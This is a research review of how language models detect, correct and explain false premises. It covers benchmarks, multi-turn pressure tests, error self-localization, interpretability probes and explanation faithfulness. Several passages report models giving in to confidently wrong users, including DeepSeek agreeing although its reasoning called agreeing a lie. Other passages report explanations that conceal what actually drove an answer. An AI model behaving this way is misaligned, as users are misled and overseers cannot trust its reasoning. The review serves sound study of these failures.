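Without a warning, even the best model missed half of the flaws. GPT-6 Luna, the recommended replacement for GPT-4o, missed about six in ten. The usual mistake was to fill a gap without telling the user. In one example, the user asked for a "person" with a certain number, but the database had no such category. A model can treat "person" as "actor" and return a query that runs without errors. Lin and colleagues examined 8,000 failures and found an unsupported assumption of this kind in 73% of them.

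Without a warning, the models noticed a flaw 32% of the time on average and identified the right type 31% of the time, which implies that they got the type right in about 97% of the cases where they noticed a flaw. This share falls to 92% with the mild warning and 85% with the strong one, probably because a model told to find a flaw will name something even when it hasn't found the real one. The answers to sound questions support this explanation, since when the strong prompt wrongly called these questions flawed, the models accepted only 32% of them as valid on average, and Qwen3.5 397B accepted almost none.

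The 2024 explanation test gave the models the same strong hint, but only on questions GPT-4o had already flagged. Some of GPT-4o's failures could be cases where it flagged a question for the wrong reason and so explained the wrong thing.

As in the recommendation study, the average in *PremiseSQL* doesn't show how much the results differed between types of flaw. With the mild warning, the 16 models overall noticed 97% of questions that contradicted themselves and 92% of those that contradicted the structure of the database, and nearly always identified the type. For ambiguous questions, they noticed 24% and identified the type in 14%. An ambiguous question need not assume anything false, so the results for contradictions are the better guide to false premises. But those results are flattering, because the prompt contained the evidence against the premise, whereas a model asked about how glaciers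 grow has to rely on its own knowledge.

### Correct at first, then giving in

*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest comparison with the 2024 results on CREPE. It tested seven models on 100 CREPE questions without hinting that anything was wrong, and Claude Sonnet 5 judged each first reply against the dataset's correction. GPT-5.6 Terra failed to state the correct position on 2 questions, Claude Sonnet 5 on 3, Gemini 3.1 Pro on 6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on 8. The small open models, all versions of Olmo 3 7B, did much worse. The version trained to follow instructions and the one trained to reason each failed on 37, and the version with neither kind of training failed on 52.

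GPT-4o, by comparison, failed on a third of its CREPE questions despite the hint. The commercial models of 2026 are almost certainly better, but the gap overstates the improvement. The human graders in 2024 also marked explanations as failures if they added a false fact, whereas *SPINE* checks only whether the explanation includes the correct position. The two studies used different samples of questions. CREPE has been public since 2022, so newer models may have been trained on its questions and corrections.

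*SPINE* mainly tested whether models stick to a correct reply. Another language model played a confident but mistaken user who argued for the false premise for up to 25 turns, adapting each message to the last reply. A model counted as collapsing if it asserted the false premise as a general truth in its own voice. Tang and colleagues also count a wrong first reply as a collapse, but the table leaves those cases out, so its last two columns cover only conversations that began with the right correction.

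| Model | Correct first reply | Gave in by turn 5 | Gave in by turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 98% | 23% | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 97% | 40% | 73% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 92% | 46% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 48% | 97% |

With 100 questions, the differences in the first column are too small to rank these four models, but those in the last column are large enough to separate GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 from the other two. Claude's result is less certain because the same model was also the judge. A human annotator agreed with the judge on 86% of a sample of 50 replies to false-premise questions, half of them judged to be collapses.

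Models often gave in to a false claim even though their written reasoning still contained the correct fact. Where Tang and colleagues had access to the reasoning, the fact was present when the model gave in in 83% of cases for Gemini and DeepSeek, and in 50% for Claude. In one conversation, the simulated user insisted that traffic lights detect cars with weight sensors. DeepSeek correctly explained that the sensors detect metal, and held out until turn 12. Its reasoning at that point described agreeing as a lie and included a plan for a corrective note, but its reply agreed and left the note out.

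These rates depend heavily on the kind of pressure. When DeepSeek faced four fixed objections instead of an adaptive opponent, it had collapsed on 20% of questions by turn 5, compared with 50% in the full test (both figures include wrong first replies). Someone with a firm belief about a parent's cancer might argue for five turns, though few real users would argue for 25 about traffic lights.

### Why the scores do not make one ranking

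These results cannot all be combined into a single table of models. Two models that appear in three of the studies show why.

| Score | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly rejected nonsense (Arena) | 91% | 37% |
| Noticed flawed recommendation requests (Chen and colleagues) | 58% | 60% |
| Noticed flawed database questions, no warning (Lin and colleagues) | 26% | 27% |
| Noticed flawed database questions, told they might contain errors (Lin and colleagues) | 48% | 71% |

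Claude leads by 54 points in the first row and trails by 23 in the last. Both results could be right, because Claude's short, direct refusals suit BullshitBench's grading, while Gemini responds more strongly to a hint that a database question may contain errors. An average of the four rows would depend mostly on which tests were included.

Much of the disagreement comes from what each study counts as success:

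| Study | What earns credit | What it measures | Was the model warned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Blanco | Naming the false part without adding a false fact | Pinpointing | Yes |
| Shafiei and colleagues | Choosing "I do not know", then choosing the right reason | Abstaining, then noticing | No, but the options gave a hint |
| Sathyanathan and colleagues | Disagreeing with a false claim | Challenging | No |
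| Arena | Clearly rejecting a nonsensical question | Challenging | No |
| Zhu and colleagues | Dealing accurately with the false premise | Challenging and, mostly, pinpointing | No |
| Chen and colleagues | Noticing a flaw, then identifying its cause | Noticing and pinpointing, separately | No |
| Lin and colleagues | Noticing a flaw, then identifying its type | Noticing and, roughly, pinpointing | Depends on the prompt |
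| Tang and colleagues | Stating the correct position, then keeping to it | Pinpointing, then resistance to pressure | No |

The questions differ as much as the scoring. Zhu and colleagues selected questions that older models got wrong, while the CREPE questions come from ordinary Reddit users, so the same model could consistently score 40% on the first set and 95% on the second. Only some studies include sound questions as well as flawed ones. DeepSeek V3.2 would have ranked first of 16 models if the database questions had all been flawed, since it noticed 90% of the flawed ones when told they might contain errors, but it accepted only 44% of the sound ones as valid.

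Ranking models by scores from different tests can misleadingly put tiny models ahead of leading ones. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, an audit of Apple's on-device model, also tested three other small models on its false-premise questions. Apple's model confidently made up answers to 69% of the questions, compared with 26% for Gemma 3 4B, 13% for Llama 3.2 3B and 7% for Ministral 3B. In the tests by Sathyanathan and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro left 26% of false claims unchallenged, so a merged ranking would put Ministral 3B well above it. But the audit's grader looked for set phrases that signal a refusal or a challenge, so a model that refused every question would have had a perfect score. The grader also counted an answer as made up only if the model rated its own confidence at 80 or more out of 100.

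Comparisons within one study avoid most of these problems, and in them newer models usually do better. On the database questions without a warning, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 noticed 26% of the flaws, GPT-5.6 Luna 31%, GPT-6 Luna 39% and GPT-6.1 Sol 42%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 noticed 28% and Opus 5.5 noticed 49%. The advantage depended on the prompt, though. With the mild warning, GPT-5.4 and GPT-6.1 Sol were too close to separate, and when the prompt stated that the question was flawed, GPT-5.4 noticed more flaws than its successor. On BullshitBench, Google's models rose from 15% with Gemini 2.0 Flash to 48% with Gemini 3 Pro, then fell to 37% with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

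## Can a model explain the errors in its own answers?

Models can often recognize a false claim of their own when someone asks them about it separately. Larger models can often find the step where their reasoning went wrong, at least once they know that the final answer is wrong. There is much less evidence that a model can explain why it made the mistake. Most experiments on finding errors use mathematics and logic problems, not false premises, so they are only indirect evidence of how well a model could explain its answer of "1906" about the San Andreas Fault.

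### Recognizing a false claim in a new conversation

An early test comes from Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. They gave ChatGPT (then running GPT-3.5) and GPT-4 three sets of 500 yes/no questions:

- Is this number prime? All the numbers were primes between 1,000 and 20,000, so the right answer was always yes.
- Did any US senator represent this state and attend this college? The right answer was always no.
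- Can a traveller get from one city to another, given a list of 12 one-way flights? The right answer was again always no.

With these fixed answers, a model that got a question wrong would have to support its answer with a specific claim, such as a factorization, a senator's name or a flight. ChatGPT answered 40% of the questions correctly and GPT-4 answered 17%, and every wrong answer came with a justification. The researchers extracted the false claim from each justification and asked the same model about it in a new session, where the model could not see its earlier answer. ChatGPT identified 67% of its false claims as false, and GPT-4 identified 87%.

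In a test by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4 answered that 9677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745, which is actually 9685. When asked separately whether 13 is a factor of 9677, GPT-4 correctly answered that it is not. Zhang and colleagues use the term "hallucination snowballing" for this pattern, in which an early mistake leads a model to add false claims that it would identify as false when asked about them separately.

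Much of this happens because the models give their answer before their explanation. GPT-4 began with "Yes" or "No" 96% of the time, and ChatGPT 98% of the time. A language model writes one small piece of text at a time and can do only a limited amount of computation for each piece. Checking whether a large number is prime probably takes more than that, so the opening "No" is partly a guess. The rest of the answer depends on that "No", and the natural way to continue is to show that the number isn't prime by giving factors. But 9677 is prime, so any factorization the model gives to show otherwise must be false.

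A model that has answered "1906" is presumably in a similar position. If the user asks how it knows, the date is already in the conversation, so giving a reason for it is easier than retracting it. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this kind of follow-up.

The 87% figure also overstates how well GPT-4 could explain its errors. The researchers had already picked out the false claim, so GPT-4 only had to judge whether it was true. For the prime numbers, the correct reply to every check was "no", so a model that tended to say "no" would have scored well without doing any arithmetic. The senator questions are more convincing evidence. GPT-4 named John P. Hale as a New Hampshire senator who had attended the University of Pennsylvania, but in the new session it correctly said he had attended Bowdoin College.

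### Reasoning first does not always mean deciding last

Asking the models to think step by step before answering eliminated errors on the senator questions and reduced the error rate to at most 10% on the primes and 30% on the flights. When GPT-4 still got an answer wrong, its reasoning contained a snowballed claim about 95% of the time. Many current models reason before they answer by default, so they are less likely to commit to an answer with their first word.

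A model's final answer may still be determined internally before it begins to reason. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) studied five small models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, on four kinds of two-choice question, such as whether a sentence about sport was plausible. They recorded each model's internal activity just before it began to reason and used a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict its final answer.

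Each probe's score is its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case. Guessing gives 0.5. On three of the tasks, AUC was above 0.9 in 14 of 15 combinations of model and task, so the models had usually settled on an answer before writing any reasoning. The exception was logical deduction, where AUC ranged from 0.69 to 0.88 and most of the models did benefit from reasoning.

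Cox and colleagues then shifted a model's internal activity toward the opposite answer while it was writing. This often changed the answer, and the reasoning changed to fit. In one case, the unaltered model stated a true premise and answered correctly. When pushed toward "yes", it wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and used this to support the wrong answer. In other cases, the models stated only true premises but drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them.

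The push is artificial, and a model trained specifically for reasoning rarely changed its answer in the same test. But the Messi example gives reason to doubt that written reasoning shows why a model got something wrong. A false premise in the reasoning may have caused the wrong answer, or the model may have invented it to support an answer it had already reached, and the text can look the same in both cases.

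### Finding the step that went wrong

A user who asks what is wrong with an answer usually can't point to the false claim, so the model has to find it. In self-localization, a model names the step where its own reasoning first went wrong.

Language models did poorly in early tests of finding errors. For *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions to simple tasks such as sorting words and doing arithmetic. In one solution, the fourth step put a list of words in alphabetical order but dropped "hypochlorite". People without special expertise agreed almost perfectly on where the first mistake was. GPT-4, the best of the five models, correctly named the first wrong step, or reported that there was none, for only 53% of the solutions. Models did much better at fixing a mistake once the researchers told them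 where it was.

However, these results provide little evidence about whether models can locate their own errors, because PaLM 2, a Google model, wrote all the solutions, including those GPT-4 judged. Only PaLM 2 was judging its own work, and it got at most 25% right. Even that figure is unreliable, because the researchers selected solutions partly by whether PaLM 2's final answer was correct. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025), a later study of students' mathematics solutions, concluded that models could not spot the errors even when they were shown a correct solution.

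Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) reached a more positive conclusion in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (version dated December 2). They tested eight models from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and GPT-OSS families, with 3 to 120 billion parameters, on six benchmarks: three of competition mathematics and one each of arithmetic word problems, commonsense questions and graduate-level science.

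Each model wrote its solution one step at a time, with a single observation, calculation or deduction in each paragraph. If the final answer was wrong, the researchers told the model so and asked for the number of the first wrong step. For comparison, they joined the same steps into continuous text and asked the model to quote the words where the error began.

To score the replies, the researchers had three Claude models independently identify the first wrong step. If at least two agreed, their choice became the reference. Otherwise, the researchers used the median. All three agreed 68% of the time. A model counted as having located its own error if it named the reference step or an earlier one, because restarting from there discards the error.

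The success rate across the eight models ranged from 36% to 90% with separate steps, compared with 17% to 67% for continuous text. Larger models generally did better and more often matched the reference step exactly. Smaller models more often named a step after the real error.

These rates don't measure accuracy, because a model that always blamed its first step would score 100%. The larger models' choices clustered around the reference step, so they evidently didn't do this, but the 90% still includes some guesses that were too early. Copying errors explain part of the gap between the two formats, since a quotation that didn't match the solution's wording counted as a failure, while a step number is easy to give. They don't explain all of it, because models with at least 14 billion parameters were also more likely to choose a point after the first error when quoting than when giving a step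 number.

The results look very different from those for GPT-4 in 2023, but so do the tests:

| | Tyen and colleagues | Samanta and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the reasoning? | PaLM 2 | The model under test |
| Did the model know that the answer was wrong? | No | Yes |
| What counted as success? | The exact step, or correctly finding no error | The reference step or any earlier one |
| Best model's result | 53% | 90% |

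Samanta and colleagues credit their models' success to dividing the solutions into separate steps. That may explain the advantage over continuous text, but not the difference from the earlier study, which also divided its solutions into steps. That difference is more likely due to better models, more lenient scoring and the warning that something was wrong. The warning served the same purpose as the hint in the 2024 test of GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B.

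### From finding an error to fixing it

After naming a step, the model discarded it and everything after it, then tried again. If an outside check against the known answer showed that the new answer was still wrong, the process repeated. This raised a measure that Samanta and colleagues call "self-correction lift" by 15% to 31%, depending on the model. The procedure corrected 34% more wrong solutions with separate steps than with continuous text.

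Finding the right step mattered because a new attempt was 2.7 times as likely to succeed when it started from reasoning without an error. In one example, Qwen 2.5 32B was asked for the distance between two parallel lines. It used a faulty method in step 3 but located the error in step 4, so its second attempt kept the faulty method and produced another wrong answer. It then located the error in step 3, switched to a different formula and got the correct distance, 7.

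Some of the gain may come from having several tries. On a multiple-choice question, each time the outside check marks an answer wrong, fewer options remain, so a model could eventually find the right one without understanding its mistake. This does not affect the comparison with continuous text, which had the same advantage.

The benefit was much smaller when the models had to judge their own answers. In the basic version, they flagged about 76% of wrong answers for correction but also about 25% of right ones. The process corrected 10.8% of the initially wrong answers but made 3.9% of the initially right ones wrong. This is closer to ordinary use, because someone who already knew the right answer would have less reason to ask.

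The models caught 59% of wrong answers when they answered questions about a solution without seeing it, up from 55%, with no increase in false alarms. This fits the snowballing results, where models often rejected their own claims once they could no longer see the original answer.

The same group has since used self-localization in training. In *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) had models restart failed solutions from the step they identified as the error and learn from the new attempts. This worked better than restarting from a random step, so the steps that models identify carry useful information about where a solution failed, even though models often identify the wrong one.

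None of this shows that a model could find a false premise behind its own answer. The benchmarks consist mostly of mathematics and reasoning problems whose questions are sound. The instructions define a step as wrong if the model can't justify it from the problem statement and earlier steps, so they exclude false premises, which are in the problem statement itself. A model that followed them for the San Andreas question could mark the year 1906 as the error and still accept the eruption, because the eruption is part of the question.

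### Accepting a premise that the model can correct

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) show in *Knowing but Not Correcting* that when a language model accepts a false premise, it often has the knowledge to correct it. They tested eight models on 300 requests with false premises, such as a request to describe the features of Tesla's Model S when it launched in 2008. Given that request alone, DeepSeek V3.2 pointed out that the car reached customers in 2012. But when the same request came with ordinary instructions about the task, DeepSeek wrote about the 2008 launch as if it had happened.

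The added instructions described the user's situation, the format of the answer and what to leave out. A user might be writing a thesis and want about 50 words in LaTeX (a document format) without extra explanations. The researchers included only premises that the model had corrected without the added instructions. They tried up to ten combinations of instructions for each premise and counted the premise as accepted if the model fully accepted it even once.

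That makes the headline rates high. In a separate test, the researchers measured how often models fully accepted the premises when all the types of instruction were present, apparently with one try per premise:

| Model | Corrected the premise without added instructions | Gave in at least once in up to ten tries | Gave in during the separate test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 96% | 90% | 30% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 94% | 84% | 60% |
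| Gemini 3 Flash | 80% | 83% | 58% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 92% | 81% | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99% | 31% | 4% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 99% | 19% | 4% |

The two small open models in the study, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5 9B, gave in at least once on 47% and 46% of the premises. The last column better reflects a single conversation, and GPT-5.1's rate there is a third of its headline rate. Even the lower rates are far above those for the bare requests, which the same six models fully accepted at most 5% of the time.

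Some of the instructions come close to requesting this result. In another test, GPT-5.1's rate rose from 18% to 61% and Gemini's from 29% to 84% when the instructions added that there was no need to verify the basics. As with the requests for one-sided articles, a model that then leaves out a correction is partly following instructions, but it could still mislead the user.

### What happens inside the model

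The models' behaviour shows that they could correct these premises. Chen, Lin and colleagues also looked for signs that a model detects the error even when it accepts the premise. They examined 134 premises that Qwen3.5 9B corrected when given alone but accepted when instructions were added.

The model's internal representation of the false claim was almost identical in the two settings, with a cosine similarity above 0.99 (1 means that the representations point in exactly the same direction). Its uncertainty about the words of the claim was also closely related across the settings. But the settings differed in attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on other parts of the text. With the added instructions, the early layers gave the claim only about 60% as much attention. Some later layers gave it at least twice as much, but by then the model's activity had already moved toward compliance.

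On this account, the model detects the error, but the instructions steer it toward compliance before the error can affect the reply. The evidence that the model detects the error is weaker than the title suggests. The model read the same words in both settings, so we would expect similar representations even if it didn't represent the claim as false. Comparing each false claim with a true version of the same sentence would be a better test.

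An intervention provides stronger evidence. The researchers computed the average difference in internal activity between correcting a false premise and going along with it, then added that difference while the model wrote its reply. Qwen3.5 9B went from correcting none of the 134 premises to correcting 58%. In a smaller comparison, the model corrected 50% of premises with the computed difference added, but only 10% with a random change of the same size. The added difference contains no facts about Tesla or any other topic, so the model must already have had the knowledge it used to make specific corrections.

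However, a refusal or a statement that the claim can't be verified also counted as a correction, so some of the improvement may be general scepticism. The intervention also lowered accuracy on a test of general knowledge and reasoning from 78% to 61%. Just telling the model to check the facts raised its correction rate to 21% without lowering that accuracy.

### The attention heads linked to false premises

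Two years earlier, in *Whispers that Shake Foundations*, Yuan, Cao and colleagues (2024) had traced false-premise errors to much smaller parts of a model called attention heads, which move information between words in a text. They found that a few of these heads in Llama 2 had an outsized influence on whether the model kept to a fact it had learned or followed a false premise.

The researchers began with facts that the model could recall, such as the year of Albert Einstein's Nobel Prize in Physics, 1921. They then changed one detail and asked about the altered fact, such as the prize he received in 1920. The 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 answered all the direct questions about films correctly, because the researchers had kept only facts it could recall, but it scored 24% on the matching false-premise questions.

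To find the heads responsible, they added an unfinished sentence to each question that asked the model for the true fact. They then ran three versions:

1. In the first run, the model read the original question, and the researchers recorded the output of every head.
2. In the second, they replaced the false detail with a placeholder such as "XX" and recorded the outputs again.
3. In the third, they restored the original question but gave one head its output from the placeholder run, while holding all the others at their outputs from the first run.

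If changing that head made the correct answer more likely, the head had been passing on the influence of the false detail. The researchers repeated this for every head over many questions and chose the heads that most often had a large effect, most of which were in the early layers. The heads they examined in detail attended mainly to neighbouring words, such as the parts of a date, and gave little weight to the connection between the date and the person.

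The researchers then switched off the selected heads, 5 in the smaller model and 15 or 20 in the larger one, at the position of the false detail. These were at most about 1% of the total.

| Model and topic | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, films | 46.5% | 77.7% |
| Llama 2 7B, prizes | 14.4% | 38.6% |
| Llama 2 13B, films | 24.3% | 59.0% |
| Llama 2 13B, prizes | 4.8% | 24.3% |

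Switching off random heads in the 7B model left the result on the film questions almost unchanged, at 46.2%. Switching off heads chosen using the prize questions worked about as well on the film questions as switching off those chosen using the film questions themselves, so the heads in this model were not specific to one subject. In the 13B model, the chosen heads carried over between subjects much less reliably.

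The method has a serious practical limitation: it can't discover a false premise, because the false words in the question must be identified before the heads there can be switched off. The scoring is also lenient. An answer counted as correct if it contained the true detail, so a reply could mention 1921 without telling the user that 1920 was wrong. The experiment is good evidence about part of the cause of these errors in Llama 2, but it doesn't make the model explain them.

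Later work has extended the general idea without retesting these heads. *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied neurons, which are smaller units in a different part of the model. In six newer models, it found a set of neurons, usually less than 0.1% of the total, whose activity predicted wrong answers to trivia questions. Amplifying these neurons generally made the models accept more false premises in FalseQA, and suppressing them had the opposite effect. With the neurons amplified, one model invented details about cats' feathers. The same neurons affected whether models gave in when a user doubted their answers and whether they followed harmful instructions. Gao and colleagues interpret the neurons as part of a general tendency to comply.

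*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) checked this work on two small Gemma models. The neurons again predicted wrong answers, but they were not unique. In one of the models, 19 of the 22 selected neurons behaved very similarly to others that the procedure had not selected, and repeating the selection on slightly different data gave a different set.

Suppressing the chosen neurons also had little effect. In one model, it lowered accuracy on trivia questions from 49.6% to 47.2%, while suppressing random neurons lowered it to 48.2%. Cavus and colleagues did not test false premises, so their work doesn't contradict the result on FalseQA, but it does make it risky to describe a particular set of neurons as *the* cause.

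*RESCUE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the newest work in this line, cites the attention-head method as a predecessor and repairs errors on mathematics and medical questions. It searches the same part of the model as the neuron studies, not the attention heads, so the evidence for the heads still comes from two versions of Llama 2, a model from 2023.

### Do models' explanations match the causes?

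All of these studies look for the cause of an error by changing the prompt or the model's internal activity. Asking the model to explain the error would be much easier, but it would work only if the explanation were faithful, meaning that it reflected what produced the answer.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this with 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. A faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. For example, a model might judge from a short profile whether a patient has heart disease and explain its decision. The observer, another language model, would then predict the first model's judgment of a slightly different patient, once with the explanation and once without it.

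The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the observer predicts 70% of the judgments correctly without the explanation and 79% with it, the explanation has made up 9 of the 30 missing percentage points, for a score of 30%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. Their explanations also helped more than those of other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This gives some support to the hypothesis that a model has privileged access to its own workings.

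Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning all five observers made the wrong prediction after reading them. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve, again hitting the men. Its explanation had not mentioned the victims' sex, which apparently decided both cases.

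These results justify some trust in models' explanations, but they may not apply to false premises. The patient profiles list factors such as age and blood pressure, so a model can reasonably be expected to mention the ones it used. A model that accepted a false premise might have to identify a much less obvious influence, such as a request for a short answer. An explanation can also help an observer predict a model's behaviour without describing how the model reached its decision.

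The position paper *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) is more pessimistic. It calls self-explanations "questionably faithful" and argues that existing faithfulness tests do not suit them, partly because a model can give different answers and explanations when asked the same question twice. This makes it hard to match an explanation to a cause.

A more direct test is to introduce a known cause for a change in the model's answer. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) adds a phrase to a prompt and checks whether the model's decision changes. If it does, a faithful explanation should mention the phrase. In the paper's example, a model first judges that Jordan, who stayed late, was being a generous colleague. With the word "secretly" added, it decides that Jordan was taking credit. An explanation that still described Jordan as generous would be unfaithful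 because it would leave out the word that changed the answer.

No published study appears to have asked a model why it accepted a false premise and compared its explanation with the actual cause. The closest evidence comes from reading the reasoning that models write before they reply, as Sathyanathan and colleagues did for false claims. That reasoning doesn't explain an error the model has already made, and the Messi example shows that a model can invent it to fit the answer.

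The Tesla request would be a good starting point for such a study. DeepSeek corrected the 2008 date until the task instructions appeared, so the instructions caused the error. The researchers could show DeepSeek its reply and ask why it had accepted the date. An explanation that mentioned the instructions would match the cause, while one that cited ignorance of the car's launch date would be false, however plausible it sounded. The test would also need requests where the instructions made no difference, because otherwise a model could get a perfect score by always citing the instructions.

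## How does a verified decomposition work?

In a verified decomposition, a model splits a false-premise question into atomic assumptions, the small statements that the asker must believe for the question to make sense. It then checks them one at a time and marks each true or false. The marked list shows which part of the question is false, so the explanation doesn't rely on a single free-text account from a model. Like a direct explanation, a verified decomposition addresses the asker's error, not the model's own.

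Wang and Blanco designed the version described here and tested how well it detects false premises. It usually did better than asking a model directly whether a question contains a false premise. But for GPT-4o with retrieved evidence, the advantage was small, and decomposition did worse on the Google searches in (QA)².

### From a question to a marked list

The procedure has four steps:

1. **Generate the assumptions.** GPT-4o lists what the question assumes, both openly and implicitly, in complete sentences. The prompt recommends thinking about what the asker intends and gives four worked examples. For "When did the great depression begin before world war 1?", the example list has three items: there was a Great Depression, there was a World War 1, and the first began before the second.
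2. **Retrieve evidence.** For (QA)² and FalseQA, a Google search restricted to Wikipedia supplies the top three articles. For CREPE, Wang and Blanco reused Wikipedia passages that an earlier system had found. Another model then ranks the sentences by how similar they are to the question and keeps up to ten.
3. **Check each assumption.** The model reads one assumption together with the evidence and answers whether it contains anything false. The prompt is the same one that Wang and Blanco use to ask about whole questions.
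4. **Combine the marks.** If every assumption is true, the question is sound. If at least one is false, it is a false-premise question.

The last step is a logical AND. Write *L*ᵢ = 1 if assumption *i* is true and *L*ᵢ = 0 if it is false. For a question with *n* assumptions, the verdict is

*L* = *L*₁ ∧ *L*₂ ∧ … ∧ *L*ₙ,

where *L* = 1 means that the question has no false premise and *L* = 0 means that it has one. No model takes part in this step, so anyone can see how the verdict follows from the marks.

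The rule flags a sound question if even one true assumption is wrongly marked false, and a longer list of assumptions gives more chances for that to happen. It also counts a false-premise question as detected even if the model rejected the wrong assumption, so a high detection score doesn't show that the model marked the assumptions correctly.

The evidence is also limited because the search uses the question, or a statement made from it, rather than each assumption. All the assumptions of a question therefore share the same ten sentences, some of which may be irrelevant to the assumption being tested.

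### The San Andreas question, step by step

Wang and Blanco show what the procedure produces for "When did the San Andreas Fault last erupt?" The search finds three useful pieces of evidence. The San Andreas is a transform fault, transform faults involve no loss of lithosphere (the earth's rigid outer layer), and most volcanic activity happens where lithosphere is being destroyed. The marked list is:

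| Assumption | Mark |
|---|---|
| The San Andreas Fault is a geological feature. | True |
| The San Andreas Fault can erupt. | False |
| The San Andreas Fault has erupted during a known time. | False |

The verdict is 1 ∧ 0 ∧ 0 = 0, so the question has a false premise. None of the evidence states that the fault can't erupt. The model has to combine the three facts, and even then they only make an eruption unlikely, because the third covers only *most* volcanic activity. The model probably also drew on what it had learned in training.

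The final step is to turn the marks into a written reply. Wang and Blanco don't print a finished reply to this question, but the list supports one such as "The San Andreas Fault is a geological feature, but it can't erupt, so it has no last eruption." That corrects the asker without explaining why the fault can't erupt. To explain why, the reply would also need to include the evidence, and a model could get that extra sentence wrong.

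Marking each assumption separately is more useful when the asker is partly right. "When did they stop using lead in pencils?" assumes that pencils once contained lead, which is false, that they no longer contain it, which is true, and that people stopped using it at a specific time, which is false. The direct explanation of the question about horses and glue confused what people used to do with what they do now. With a list, the model at least has to mark the two separately.

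A list can also miss the false premise. Wang and Blanco present "Why are ice cubes mostly clear but icebergs are white?" as a question with a false assumption, yet all four assumptions on its list carry a mark of true:

- Ice cubes and icebergs consist of water.
- Ice cubes are mostly clear.
- Icebergs are white.
- The two can differ in colour although the material is the same.

Under the AND rule, the question counts as sound, so either the procedure failed here or the question doesn't belong among the examples. According to the retrieved evidence, icebergs look white because snow covers them, so the false belief might be that the white material is the ice itself. The list of assumptions doesn't include that belief, so the check couldn't reject it.

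### How good are the generated assumptions?

GPT-4o generated 23,251 assumptions for the 4,948 test questions, or 4.7 per question. To see whether they were sound, Wang and Blanco inspected the lists for 200 questions from each dataset. They did the same for two weaker models, which produced shorter lists with more mistakes:

| Model | Assumptions per question | Sound, (QA)² | Sound, CREPE | Sound, FalseQA |
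|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.7 | 98% | 95% | 95% |
| Llama 3 70B | 3.4 | 90% | 87% | 90% |
| Mistral 7B | 3.2 | 82% | 83% | 75% |

These percentages measure precision. Wang and Blanco do not report recall, because nobody can say what a complete list of a question's assumptions would be. For the question about ice cubes, they ask whether it is worth listing that water can freeze in the shape of a cube, and many similar assumptions could be added.

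To detect false premises, though, the list only has to include the false assumptions, and a complete answer exists for those. Wang and Blanco could have counted how often GPT-4o's list contained the false premise that CREPE's annotators had written down. That would have been more informative than precision, because a list of trivially true assumptions would have perfect precision without containing any false premise.

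### Does decomposition detect more false premises?

The table compares decomposition with direct prompting, which means asking the model in a single query whether the question has a false assumption. The scores are accuracy for (QA)² and FalseQA, and F1 for CREPE.

| Model and method | (QA)² | CREPE | FalseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, direct, no evidence | 72.32 | 62.62 | 73.77 |
| GPT-4o, decomposition, no evidence | 71.39 | 69.52 | 82.88 |
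| OpenAI o1, direct, no evidence | 75.08 | 67.24 | 80.81 |
| GPT-4o, direct, evidence | 76.46 | 69.24 | 83.91 |
| GPT-4o, decomposition, evidence | 73.86 | 69.91 | 86.02 |
| Llama 3 70B, direct, evidence | 63.33 | 62.32 | 77.66 |
| Llama 3 70B, decomposition with GPT-4o's assumptions, evidence | 65.79 | 70.05 | 85.43 |
| Llama 3 70B, decomposition with its own assumptions, evidence | 66.97 | 68.91 | 79.10 |

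Without evidence, decomposition raised GPT-4o's score by 7 points on CREPE and 9 on FalseQA, about as much as retrieving evidence did. GPT-4o evidently already had many of the relevant facts and used them once the assumption was written as a plain statement. With decomposition alone, it also beat o1, an OpenAI model from 2024 that reasons at length before answering, on both datasets.

With evidence, decomposition's advantage was much smaller, at 2.1 points on FalseQA and 0.7 on CREPE, and on (QA)² it scored lower than direct prompting, 73.86 to 76.46. A plausible reason for the lower score is that people tend to state their false premises openly in search queries, so splitting the question uncovers little, while every additional check is another chance to reject something true. The difference is about 15 questions out of 570. By McNemar's test, it would be significant only if there were fewer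 than about 60 questions that exactly one of the two methods got right, and Wang and Blanco do not report how many there were. Their significance tests compare each method with and without evidence, not decomposition with direct prompting.

Wang and Blanco write that decomposition gives state-of-the-art results on all three datasets. On (QA)², it beats the best earlier score of 64%, but their own direct prompt did better. On FalseQA, its score of 86.02% is effectively tied with the earlier record of 86.00%, set by a model trained on that dataset. Matching that record without training on the dataset is still impressive.

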